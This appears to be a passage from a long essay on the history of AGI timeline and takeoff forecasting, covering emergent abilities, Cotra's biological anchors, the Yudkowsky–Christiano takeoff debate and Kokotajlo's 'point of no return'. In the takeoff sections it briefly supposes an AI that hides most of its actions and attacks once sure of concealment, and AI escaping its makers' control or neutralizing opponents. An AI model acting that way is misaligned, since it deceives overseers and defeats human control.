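Another of their examples bears on the key-insight view. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's one-directional design was at fault, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, so the task had required more scale rather than a new idea. But no one had known beforehand how much scale it would take, which is a problem for anyone trying to predict the date of AGI by extrapolating a curve.

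A year later came a deflationary explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a sum has a five-token answer and the model gets credit only if all five tokens are right. If its chance of getting each token right is *p*, and the tokens are independent, its chance of getting credit is *p*⁵. With longer answers the effect is stronger:

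| Chance that each token is right | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The left-hand column can rise steadily while the right-hand one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, the small models scored slightly better than chance, which earlier tests had been too short to show. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

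This explains many of the graphs well, but it is less reassuring about takeoff than it sounds, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. If a research project takes twenty steps and mistakes can't be corrected, an AI that improves from 90% to 99% reliability per step goes from finishing one project in eight to four in five. Giving partial credit would make the improvement easier to predict, but employers would still notice an abrupt change in what the AI could do for them.

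Some jumps in performance also remain under fairer scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models gave to the correct answers on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Even on this continuous measure, performance began to improve only once a model's loss fell below a certain level.

Chance also affects whether a capability seems to emerge suddenly. Developers start training from random parameter values, and researchers studying scaling have usually trained only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of different random starting values, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups depending on whether they had learned a method that worked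 on longer numbers. The split remained when the team used a continuous score. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model of each size could have seen either smooth improvement or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the starting values.

Zhao's results don't fully support either side. An individual model either can do the task or can't, with little in between, so the jumps are not just an effect of scoring. But the ability need not appear at a particular size. A model must reach some minimum size, but that may be far smaller than the size at which people first notice the ability.

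*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing happening inside models during training. The study used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence, which requires looking back to the right earlier place. Its probability of answering correctly stayed very low, then rose sharply within a short stretch of training, just as the model learned where to look. Copying the later attention pattern into an earlier version of the same model produced most of the ability at once. Larger models learned the task earlier on average and failed less often.

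This suggests how loss can fall smoothly even when abilities appear suddenly. If a model learns many thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, the average loss across them can still fall steadily. Zhao and Baherwani's experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and training hundreds of copies of a leading model to check the result would be very expensive.

Results are mixed on how well forecasters can predict particular abilities, whatever causes the jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. Some of this irregularity came from the experiments rather than the abilities, since one test of common sense gave irregular results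 in one laboratory's setup and regular results in another's.

Better methods help predict test scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a curve to smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was below three percentage points. But 6.7 times is less than one order of magnitude, and the fit left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, where an ability might be about to emerge. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks. Its average error was about two points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

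By late 2026 most researchers in the dispute had stopped defending either extreme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the review, it is still unknown which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to predict. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on this finding.

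Takeoff depends heavily on whether the next level of AI requires one skill or many. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive tasks, so a leap in any single skill brings it only slightly closer, and average performance across skills is a better guide to progress. Yudkowsky's threshold is the point at which AI can do AI research unaided. If AI needs only one or two more abilities to reach it, a jump in those abilities could matter enormously without any unusual change in the loss curve.

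### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky revised some of his views after GPT-3. In a discussion published in November 2021, he wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalize, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. He thought the truth had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own position in their debate had been. He had argued in that debate that an AI would have to improve itself to gain ability quickly, but he could now imagine developers scaling a system up to somewhat above human level without any self-improvement.

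He concluded that if scale alone can produce fast gains, they can come well before an AI starts to rewrite itself, so it had become more plausible that the world would spend a while with AGI that was not yet superintelligent. He wasn't sure this would help anyone. His revised view doesn't fit the old pairing, because AGI could arrive faster than he had expected while a pause before superintelligence becomes more plausible.

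He also did not accept the scaling hypothesis. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, he guessed that scaling it up would not be enough to produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long from there. He seemed to count even about six years as long, since he added that parents conceiving a child that month might have a fair chance of seeing the child live to start kindergarten, in about September 2028. Developers have since combined scale with new kinds of training, such as rewarding models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress since then doesn't show whether he was right about scale alone.

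## 2020 to 2022: Open Philanthropy's forecast from training compute

The scaling hypothesis gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate, but nobody knew how far the trend had to continue to reach transformative AI (TAI). Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She defined TAI as software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Roughly, it would raise the growth of the world economy from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. She pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, so her milestone is close to AGI.

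Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. She then projected algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending to estimate when somebody could afford the training run.

### The compute needed with 2020 algorithms

The main formula multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of FLOP the model uses to do one second's worth of human thinking. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of such thinking the model must do before it gets useful feedback. D is the number of rounds of feedback it needs. D grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many rounds.

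Cotra set F by comparison with the brain. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed a model would need ten times as much because the designs of 2020 seemed crude. At the usual ratio of computation to parameters, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

Cotra was most uncertain about H. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, but a model that is learning how to master new skills might have to practice one for months before anyone can tell how well it learned. She thought H could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years, and the choice of H alone moves the median requirement from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 10³⁸.

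She therefore treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses, or "anchors", and added three more from biology:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
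| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network gets feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network gets feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more than evolution did | 10% |

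Cotra set the weights by judgment. She considered the long-horizon anchor a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it, or an anchor requiring less compute, would work. She gave most weight to medium horizons because developers could probably break long tasks into shorter ones, or use human ratings as early feedback. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because AI models need far more examples than people do.

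Cotra also used a market argument to discount the lifetime anchor. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She ruled out compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

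At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, which is more than AlphaStar's whole training run used. Over several hundred million years, that adds up to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put 90% probability on this being enough to train transformative AI, because engineers can choose cleaner goals and waste less effort than natural selection. For the remaining 10%, she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

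### From FLOP to a date

For algorithms, Cotra started from OpenAI's ImageNet estimate, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of about two to three years, because researchers can't optimize directly for transformative AI before it exists, as they can for an image test. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. For hardware, she assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025.

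As an example, take a medium horizon of 30,000 seconds, about a working day, and 3 × 10¹³ rounds of feedback, which is in line with her median for short horizons. The requirement in 2020 is then 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹³, or about 10³⁴ FLOP. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the requirement halves every two and a half years, and that spending doubles at the same pace after 2025:

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the largest run | FLOP affordable |
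|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $16 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3.9 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $64 billion | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 9.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $256 billion | 2.6 × 10³¹ |

The lines cross around 2044. They cross about eight years earlier with the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP and eleven years later with the long-horizon median of 10³⁸ FLOP, but the later crossing happens only if someone is willing to pay $4 trillion for a training run.

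Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements, sometimes with more cautious inputs. For the lifetime anchor, for example, she assumed that the requirement would halve only every three and a half years and fall by at most a factor of 100. She summarized the result as a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% on the conservative inputs, 18% on her best guess and 45% on the aggressive ones. The conservative median was 2090. The same method could therefore support a forecast of transformative AI within fifteen years or in seventy, depending on the inputs.

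### No decisive insight, and no takeoff

In this model, a new idea can change the date only by lowering the FLOP needed, and Cotra assumed that ideas would lower it at a steady rate. In the example above, a discovery that cuts the requirement tenfold brings transformative AI forward by less than three years, and a hundredfold cut brings it forward by five and a half years. On the key-insight view, by contrast, the date could depend on a single idea. Cotra considered "breakthrough" progress that makes an impossible training run feasible, but where she thought even evolution's compute might not be enough, she assumed that no breakthrough would come before 2100.

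The model estimates the year in which a particular training run becomes affordable, but not how capable AI will be five years earlier or how quickly it will improve afterwards, so it provides little information about takeoff. Cotra expected useful AI before that training run. She thought models with short horizons could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of paid work, such as customer service and routine programming. But the forecast doesn't account for how the work done by such AI could affect later progress. If AI doubled the pace of AI research in 2035, every number in the table for 2040 would stay the same.

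### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. He said that forecasters can graph only the first, and that biology doesn't help because it shows only how much computation one very different process happened to use.

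He compared this to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. AI uses energy very differently from a brain, and he expected it to use computation just as differently.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that new knowledge reduces the compute needed at a steady rate. At the rate Cotra assumed, the techniques of 2006 should have matched the AI of 2021 when given about fifty times the compute. But researchers in 2006 had no reliable way to turn more compute into better results. In 2007, a winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because training one much larger model didn't work. He expected the builders of AGI to find another route that used compute in a new way, rather than follow Cotra's route with less compute.

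This made him think her dates were too late, since knowledge accumulates and researchers look hard for methods that need less compute. He also noticed that her median was thirty years away, which fit a half-joking rule he credited to Charles Platt that AI forecasters always expect AGI in thirty years. He would not name a year himself, but he advised discarding her estimate and not counting on more than two years' warning.

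The main reply to Yudkowsky came from Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and a separate response to Yudkowsky, he argued that the method gives a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. Once developers can afford a very expensive way to build it, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. An unforeseen method would therefore make the date earlier without invalidating the limit. Cotra had said much the same in her report, but she treated the result as a central estimate because data, testing or regulation might hold AI back even when the compute was affordable.

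Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on electricity use seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had reached roughly an insect's abilities when it used roughly an insect's power. He thought computation did show this kind of pattern. He also didn't mind the comparison with Moravec. He thought Moravec's forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 was impressively close for 1988, at least compared with the common belief that it was nowhere in sight.

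The idea of an upper limit answers much of the objection, but only if the compute-heavy route leads to transformative AI at all. Yudkowsky also doubted that it would, because he suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would level off not far above GPT-3's abilities. In the dialogue, he has Open Philanthropy point out that if the route might fail, the estimate could be too early as well as too late. He granted that this was partly fair, and claimed only that we can learn very little about the date from biology and that, separately, his own view of AI made him expect AGI sooner.

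### Cotra's update in 2022

Some months later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 15% probability of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that AI might not need to automate science in general, as she had imagined in 2020. She now thought it might be enough to automate most of AI research, because the improved AI could then automate everything else. If researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, and AI made their field ten times as productive, they would need only one year.

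The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Developers can train an AI to write code using an enormous amount of existing code, so it doesn't have to master unfamiliar skills the way a person does. Cotra therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that training would take little more than scaling up a language model to about the size of a brain.

Other changes were more routine. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, a difference equal to almost three years of growth on the path above. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and some test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. She also thought useful AI products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms than her fixed trends allowed for.

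The Chinchilla result pushed Cotra the other way, even though it made training more efficient. She set the model's size by comparison with the brain and then worked out how much data a model of that size would need, and Chinchilla implied that it would need more. A forecaster who fixed the target loss and let the size vary would have drawn the opposite conclusion. One of Cotra's readers took this as a sign that she trusted the brain comparison too much, which seems right.

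In the update, she expected transformative AI sooner partly because she now expected AI to speed up AI research, so her view of takeoff had begun to shorten her timelines. She thought coding models would take over more and more of the research process, perhaps quite rapidly, which would make takeoff continuous but possibly fast. She still didn't expect a sudden jump after someone stumbled on a "deep core of intelligence".

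### How the inputs fared

Cotra's forecast of spending was much more accurate than most. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025, more than three times what they expected for 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were both fairly close.

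She had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but according to Epoch AI's figures it tripled each year. Developers also ran each training run for longer, which she had not modeled. Altogether, her inputs implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by 600 and the second by 140,000.

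The ImageNet estimate is part of the explanation. By 2020 researchers had found many of the easy improvements on that test, while general-purpose models had much more room to improve. But even the ImageNet figure implied growth of nearly 70% a year. Cotra lowered that rate to allow for the difference between an image test and transformative AI, and the adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction.

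*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also reports that John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which adds feedback from AI to research, and got AGI in 2030. The result shows how much of the gap between 2050 and 2030 came from the growth rates rather than from the comparison with biology. The 2030 date could still be wrong, because the amount of compute AGI requires is still a guess.

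So far, Yudkowsky has been right that the forecast was too late, but not for the reason he stressed. Progress came mostly from larger training runs and better versions of existing methods, both of which can count as growth in effective compute. The closest thing to a new approach was training models to reason at length before they answer, and developers added this to large language models rather than replacing them.

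### The dispute of December 2025

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, to which it had close ties, of basing funding decisions on timelines that were too long and estimates of the chance of catastrophe that were too low. His main example on timelines was Cotra's median of 2050. He recalled staff telling him that views like hers would decide whether MIRI got grants. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT, and said that merely letting them argue their case did not count.

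Several people disagreed. One wrote that many staff had expected transformative AI within thirty years and had aimed most of their AI safety grants at such scenarios because they thought they could do more good there. Another had organized a forecasting exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, in which eight participants gave median dates for AGI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. A third, who had worked on Davidson's model, said its basic argument was in place by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT.

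However, Karnofsky's median at the end of 2021 was around 2060, later than Cotra's. Recollections of what staff believed are also not enough to establish where the money went. That would require counting the grants and examining the reasons for them.

Cotra's detailed model of compute did not by itself make AGI look near. She reached a date of 2050, whereas the middle forecast at Oxford in 2017, three years before GPT-3, was 2034. Others got earlier dates by changing her model's inputs. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, adapted the model and got a median of 2036 for when the compute would be available. Another forecaster recalled replacing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet that seemed wrong and ending up with a median of about 2030.

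## 2020 to 2022: whether near AGI leaves time for a slow takeoff

Cotra's model gave a date for transformative AI but mostly did not describe the years around it. Paul Christiano had already described those years in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". By 2021 he had replaced Hanson as Yudkowsky's main opponent on takeoff speed.

### Christiano's economic test

Christiano measured takeoff by the growth of the world economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year normally also doubles over any four-year period that includes that year. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

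According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years. In annual terms, the speeds are:

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" takeoff would therefore still be far faster than the Industrial Revolution. Christiano expected the step from AI that could produce 50% annual growth to AI that could produce 100% to take years, rather than months or decades. He gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

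Christiano reasoned that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If the worse version is nearly as useful and many people are trying, somebody will build it first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half the money would probably have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Whoever built that one would have had six months of enormous profits. He also argued that some AI will be mediocre at improving AI before any AI is great at it. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal.

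### Whether slow takeoff brings the effects of AI sooner

Christiano concluded in an essay that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line and then debated it with Christiano (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later from now, even if they expect them earlier relative to superintelligence.

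Both statements can be true, because a slower takeoff means earlier big changes only if the date of superintelligence stays the same. Suppose a gradualist expects superintelligence in 2060 after ten years of very rapid growth, while someone else expects it in 2035 with no warning. The gradualist expects big changes before superintelligence, but they would start in 2050, fifteen years after the other person expects superintelligence to arrive.

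Christiano did expect a fairly long wait. In early 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes its author's long-held assumption that "slow takeoff" meant AI was far away. It notes that Christiano, who probably popularized the term, happened to expect both long timelines and smooth progress. So the gradualists also paired a timeline with a takeoff speed, and some readers thought long timelines were part of the definition of "slow takeoff".

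### Why weaker AI might change little

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AI would come before stronger AI, but denied that it would have a proportionate effect. He compared AI to earlier technologies. The first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining, and early nuclear systems produced little net power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not slower versions of a working airplane. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and attracted a tenth as many transactions.

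He also thought that laws and institutions would keep weaker AI out of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. Flawless translation software would leave the legal barriers to trade and migration in place. He mainly expected world output to grow by about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no four-year doubling first.

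Christiano's essay answered the point about delays by arguing that today's AI spreads slowly and very powerful AI will spread quickly, so AI between the two should take an intermediate length of time. This works if the obstacles shrink steadily as AI improves, but Yudkowsky expected some of them to hold until an AI could get around them altogether. In his example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, while one that was certain of hiding everything might attack. An AI's behavior would then change abruptly even if its ability to hide its actions improved smoothly.

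In a follow-up discussion a week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether investors would make AI progress more gradual by funding useful AI early. Yudkowsky said he had read about the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande weeks before the related sharp market falls. If financial markets, which have many participants and are easy to enter, could react that late, he saw no reason to expect better foresight from investors in AI.

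They also argued over how big a jump DeepMind's Go programs had been. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength. DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put DeepMind about 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano had started the conversation with an estimate of five or six years, and he settled on about ten after allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the measurement. By AI Impacts' standard, a ten-year jump just qualifies as a moderate discontinuity.

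Christiano attributed the jump in Go programs' ability to how little anyone had invested in Go before. He thought such jumps become rarer as a technology becomes important and attracts money, and he accepted "innovation" versus "industry" as a fair description of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. By 2021 deep learning looked to him like a typical industry, with companies raising tens of billions of dollars and surprises getting smaller. But he agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI ever jumped as Go programs' ability had.

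That concession narrows the dispute considerably. Heavy investment makes it less likely that a large, cheap improvement has gone unnoticed, but it offers less protection against a threshold like the reactor's.

### Human evolution as evidence of a jump

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about whether brain design or language set humans apart from chimpanzees. Christiano objected to the example on different grounds. He argued that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. Simple changes may have existed that would have made them much better at both, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. AI companies want useful products and would make such changes as soon as they could. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that spends years improving its products without a sales department. When it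 opens one, sales leap, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution hadn't selected humans for physics either. It had selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear plants. He concluded, as he had in 2008, that a small change to a mind can have large effects. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when people deliberately try to build general AI, and that GPT-3 was already broad in a way no animal is, though shallow.

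The existence of humans shows that a design as general as theirs is possible, but not that developers will find one before less general AI has had time to change the economy. Christiano's test depends on which happens first. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the related point that the human case suggests a jump in the returns to intelligence, but perhaps not in intelligence itself.

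Putting a number on the comparison does not help much. About seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period separate humans from chimpanzees. If the same fraction applied to the history of AI since 1955, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes this calculation, calls it very forced, and sides with Christiano on evolution.

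### A forecast they could check

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a disagreement that could be tested before the takeoff was over. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded their odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem below 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold above 16%.

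Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would take it as a sign that progress depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on slow, smooth scaling. A leading gradualist was thus treating one event as evidence for both short timelines and a fast takeoff, because he thought both depended on how AI progress works. The key-insight view had once linked them in a similar way, through a third belief.

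Google DeepMind reached silver in 2024 with 28 points. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the system then ran for two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a Gemini model scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 contest. It read the problems in ordinary language and solved five of the six within the 4.5 hours that contestants get, and the contest's coordinators graded its answers. An OpenAI model solved the same five. Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true.

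Yudkowsky had given a gold a probability of 16%, against Christiano's 8%, though he too had thought it fairly unlikely. By Christiano's scoring, an observer should double the weight they give to Yudkowsky's views relative to Christiano's, but Christiano agreed in the discussion that it would be reasonable to update much less. Neither model solved the sixth problem, and Christiano had said in advance that a gold without the hardest problem would change his view less.

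The result is also better evidence that AGI will arrive soon than that it will arrive suddenly. The score rose seven points in a year, from silver to gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the unsolved one was much harder than anything AI had managed.

Bets on economic growth were more relevant to takeoff but harder to arrange. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, caused by automation. Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, which would leave him little time to use the money.

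### What the test requires if AGI is near

Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow only if a four-year doubling of world output is complete before the first one-year doubling. If the one-year doubling is less than four years away, the four-year doubling must already have begun for takeoff to be slow. This is true regardless of who was right about evolution or Go.

To turn this into a claim about AGI, suppose that the one-year doubling starts as soon as AGI arrives. Suppose also that world output grows at 2.8% a year until the end of 2026. The table shows how fast it must grow after that for takeoff to count as slow:

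| AGI arrives at the start of | Four-year doubling must begin by the start of | Growth needed each year from 2027 until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2024 | 84% |
| 2029 | 2025 | 38% |
| 2030 | 2026 | 25% |
| 2031 | 2027 | 19% |

In the third row, output grew only 2.8% in 2026, the first of the four years, so it has to grow by a factor of about 1.95 over the remaining three, or 25% a year. If AGI arrives at the start of 2027, no growth rate is high enough, because the four years are already over. If it arrives in 2040, growth can stay ordinary until 2036.

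World output has never grown at close to these rates, so someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economic explosion immediately afterwards should think a slow takeoff very unlikely by this test. Each year of ordinary growth makes it even less likely, unless the expected date of AGI also moves later. After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, one forum commenter gave this as a reason for growing more confident in a fast takeoff, arguing that if superintelligence was only a few years away, weaker AI had hardly any time left to double the economy.

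So short timelines and fast takeoff go together again, this time because slow takeoff is defined as requiring four years of extraordinary growth. The link no longer depends on a missing insight. Davidson later studied a related trade-off in a model that forecasts timelines and takeoff together.

The link depends on the assumption that explosive growth follows AGI immediately. If AGI is very expensive to run at first, or governments restrict it, the one-year doubling might start five years after AGI. If AGI arrived in 2029, the four-year doubling could then run from 2030 to 2034, and takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test despite the early date.

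Failing the test also doesn't show that abilities jumped. Suppose AI improves along a steady curve to superintelligence, and companies need three years to put each new system to use. If superintelligence faces the same delay, both doublings come three years later and the gap between them is unchanged. But if superintelligence can build its own factories without waiting for anyone to adopt it, its effects may arrive before the weaker systems' effects. World output would then go from ordinary to explosive growth with little in between, even though no system was far ahead of the trend in ability.

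### Kokotajlo's case against measuring takeoff by output

In December 2020, before most of these arguments, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that world output was a poor guide to both timelines and takeoff. He thought the key moment for AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, and that this would probably come before economic growth speeds up.

Advances in AI lead to both economic growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be useless for most of that, but it might be enough to control a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret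 instead of selling it.

Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and this would have been very hard to reverse. Yet world output was still on roughly its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on such comparisons, and this one is limited because the Europeans conquered other people, while AI would have to escape the control of its makers. It does show that power can shift decisively while economic growth looks normal.

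For takeoff he proposed looking at conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that small failures give warning of large ones, the leading AI systems differ from one another, people are alarmed about the risk, many projects are close to the front, and the world is already strange. He described two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's disagree:

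| | What happens | Kokotajlo's definition | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow adoption** | Weaker AI is profitable and alarms people for years, but growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30% | Slow | Fast |
| **Expensive AGI** | A government project suddenly builds AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly | Fast | Slow |

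Kokotajlo admitted that his definition was imprecise, but preferred it because it captured what he cared about. The five conditions need not change together, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether takeoff had been slow. Christiano's test could at least be settled by looking up statistics, provided they were still being collected.

Some of the replies strengthened the case. One reader cited economic research finding that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can lower output at first, because firms have to reorganize around them. Another had doubted short timelines mainly because rapid economic growth seemed far off, and now realized that this was no reason to think the danger was far off too. That reader later gave about an 80% chance that language models would not push annual growth above 20% within ten years, and about an 80% chance that serious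 risks from AI persuasion would appear in the same period.

Christiano was not convinced and, by Kokotajlo's account, still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products. Companies could then use a system and get large economic gains from it in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. This answers much of the worry about slow adoption, but it doesn't show that a slow takeoff could fit into the time left if AGI is very near.

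## 2023: Davidson's model of timelines and takeoff together

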